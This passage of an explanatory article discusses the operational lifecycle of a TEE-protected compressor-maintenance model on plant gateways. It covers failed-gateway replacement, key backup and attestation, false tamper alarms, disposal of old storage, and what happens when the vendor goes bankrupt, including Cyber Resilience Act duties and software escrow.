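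The contract should specify who pays for a replacement and how long the plant may keep using the old model. A gateway with a replaceable processor module would make replacement cheaper if the next module offers a comparable TEE. It may not; Intel, for example, removed SGX from its ordinary processors.

### A gateway fails at two in the morning

Nobody can copy the failed gateway's device key to another machine. This keeps a thief from moving the model, but it also prevents the plant from doing an ordinary restore from backup.

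CENELEC's draft requires devices that store their own settings to support backup and recovery to a known secure state. It warns that keys in a backup usually lose the protection they had on the device, and advises backing them up separately and more securely. For the compressor, the backup should contain the plant's settings and the encrypted model file but not the device key. A replacement device uses its own key and requests a new copy of the model.

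With a spare that the maker has already registered, the exchange could go as follows:

1. A technician disconnects the failed gateway, installs the spare and loads the plant's settings after the spare has checked that the backup is intact.
2. The spare installs any missing updates and sends its attestation evidence to the maker's server.
3. The server releases the model key to the spare and blocks the old gateway.
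4. The control room compares the first predictions with recent ones before relying on them.

The second step can fail if the spare has spent three years on a shelf. Its firmware may no longer be on the approved list, its certificate may have expired, and its clock battery may be flat. Starting the spare twice a year and letting it update would reveal these problems during working hours.

An attacker could also phone the maker's night desk, falsely report a failed gateway, and might persuade a tired employee to approve an unknown device. The night desk should therefore be able to release the key only to registered spares, and only for a few days at a time. A second person should confirm the replacement the next morning.

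The failure may be a false tamper alarm rather than a hardware fault. CENELEC notes that harsh conditions make it hard to design a tamper response that works reliably and never goes off by accident. For example, strong vibration beside a compressor might trip a case sensor and cause the device to erase the model key. The technician should then restore the key instead of replacing a working machine.

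The old gateway still holds secrets. If it no longer starts, it can't erase them, so someone has to remove and destroy its storage or return it to the maker in a sealed package. The plant will prefer to destroy the storage if it also contains process data.

The plant can also wait until morning to deal with the gateway, because one night without a new lifetime estimate hardly matters. A maker that needs a round-the-clock service to keep its customers' machines running has probably given the model a task it shouldn't perform.

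### When the vendor disappears

If the compressor maker goes bankrupt, its key server may shut down within weeks. Gateways with renewable leases will then stop making predictions when their leases run out, even though the gateways themselves still work. Gateways with a sealed key can continue, but they won't receive updates or approved hashes for new firmware.

The Cyber Resilience Act offers limited help. It requires manufacturers to set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, of at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A manufacturer that is about to cease operations must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but these rules do not keep its key server running after it closes.

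The plant can ask for an escrow agreement before it buys. A neutral third party would hold a final software release that needs no lease, along with the keys needed to install it, and would hand them over only if the maker became insolvent or ended support. The release could still keep the weights inside the TEE, so the plant would get a working model but not a readable copy of the weights. The plant would be wise to test the release on a spare gateway once a year, because a package that nobody has installed may be missing a file or a password.

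Such a release must not let anyone bypass the maker's protections while the maker is still in business. Splitting the installation key between the escrow agent and a second trustee would prevent either from using it alone. The keys should also differ for each customer.

Even with escrow, nobody will fix new flaws in the unsupported gateway. The plant can disconnect the gateway from outside networks and keep using it for advice, or remove it and return to scheduled maintenance. If the gateway stays, its software will remain at the last approved version, while the compressor may run for another decade.
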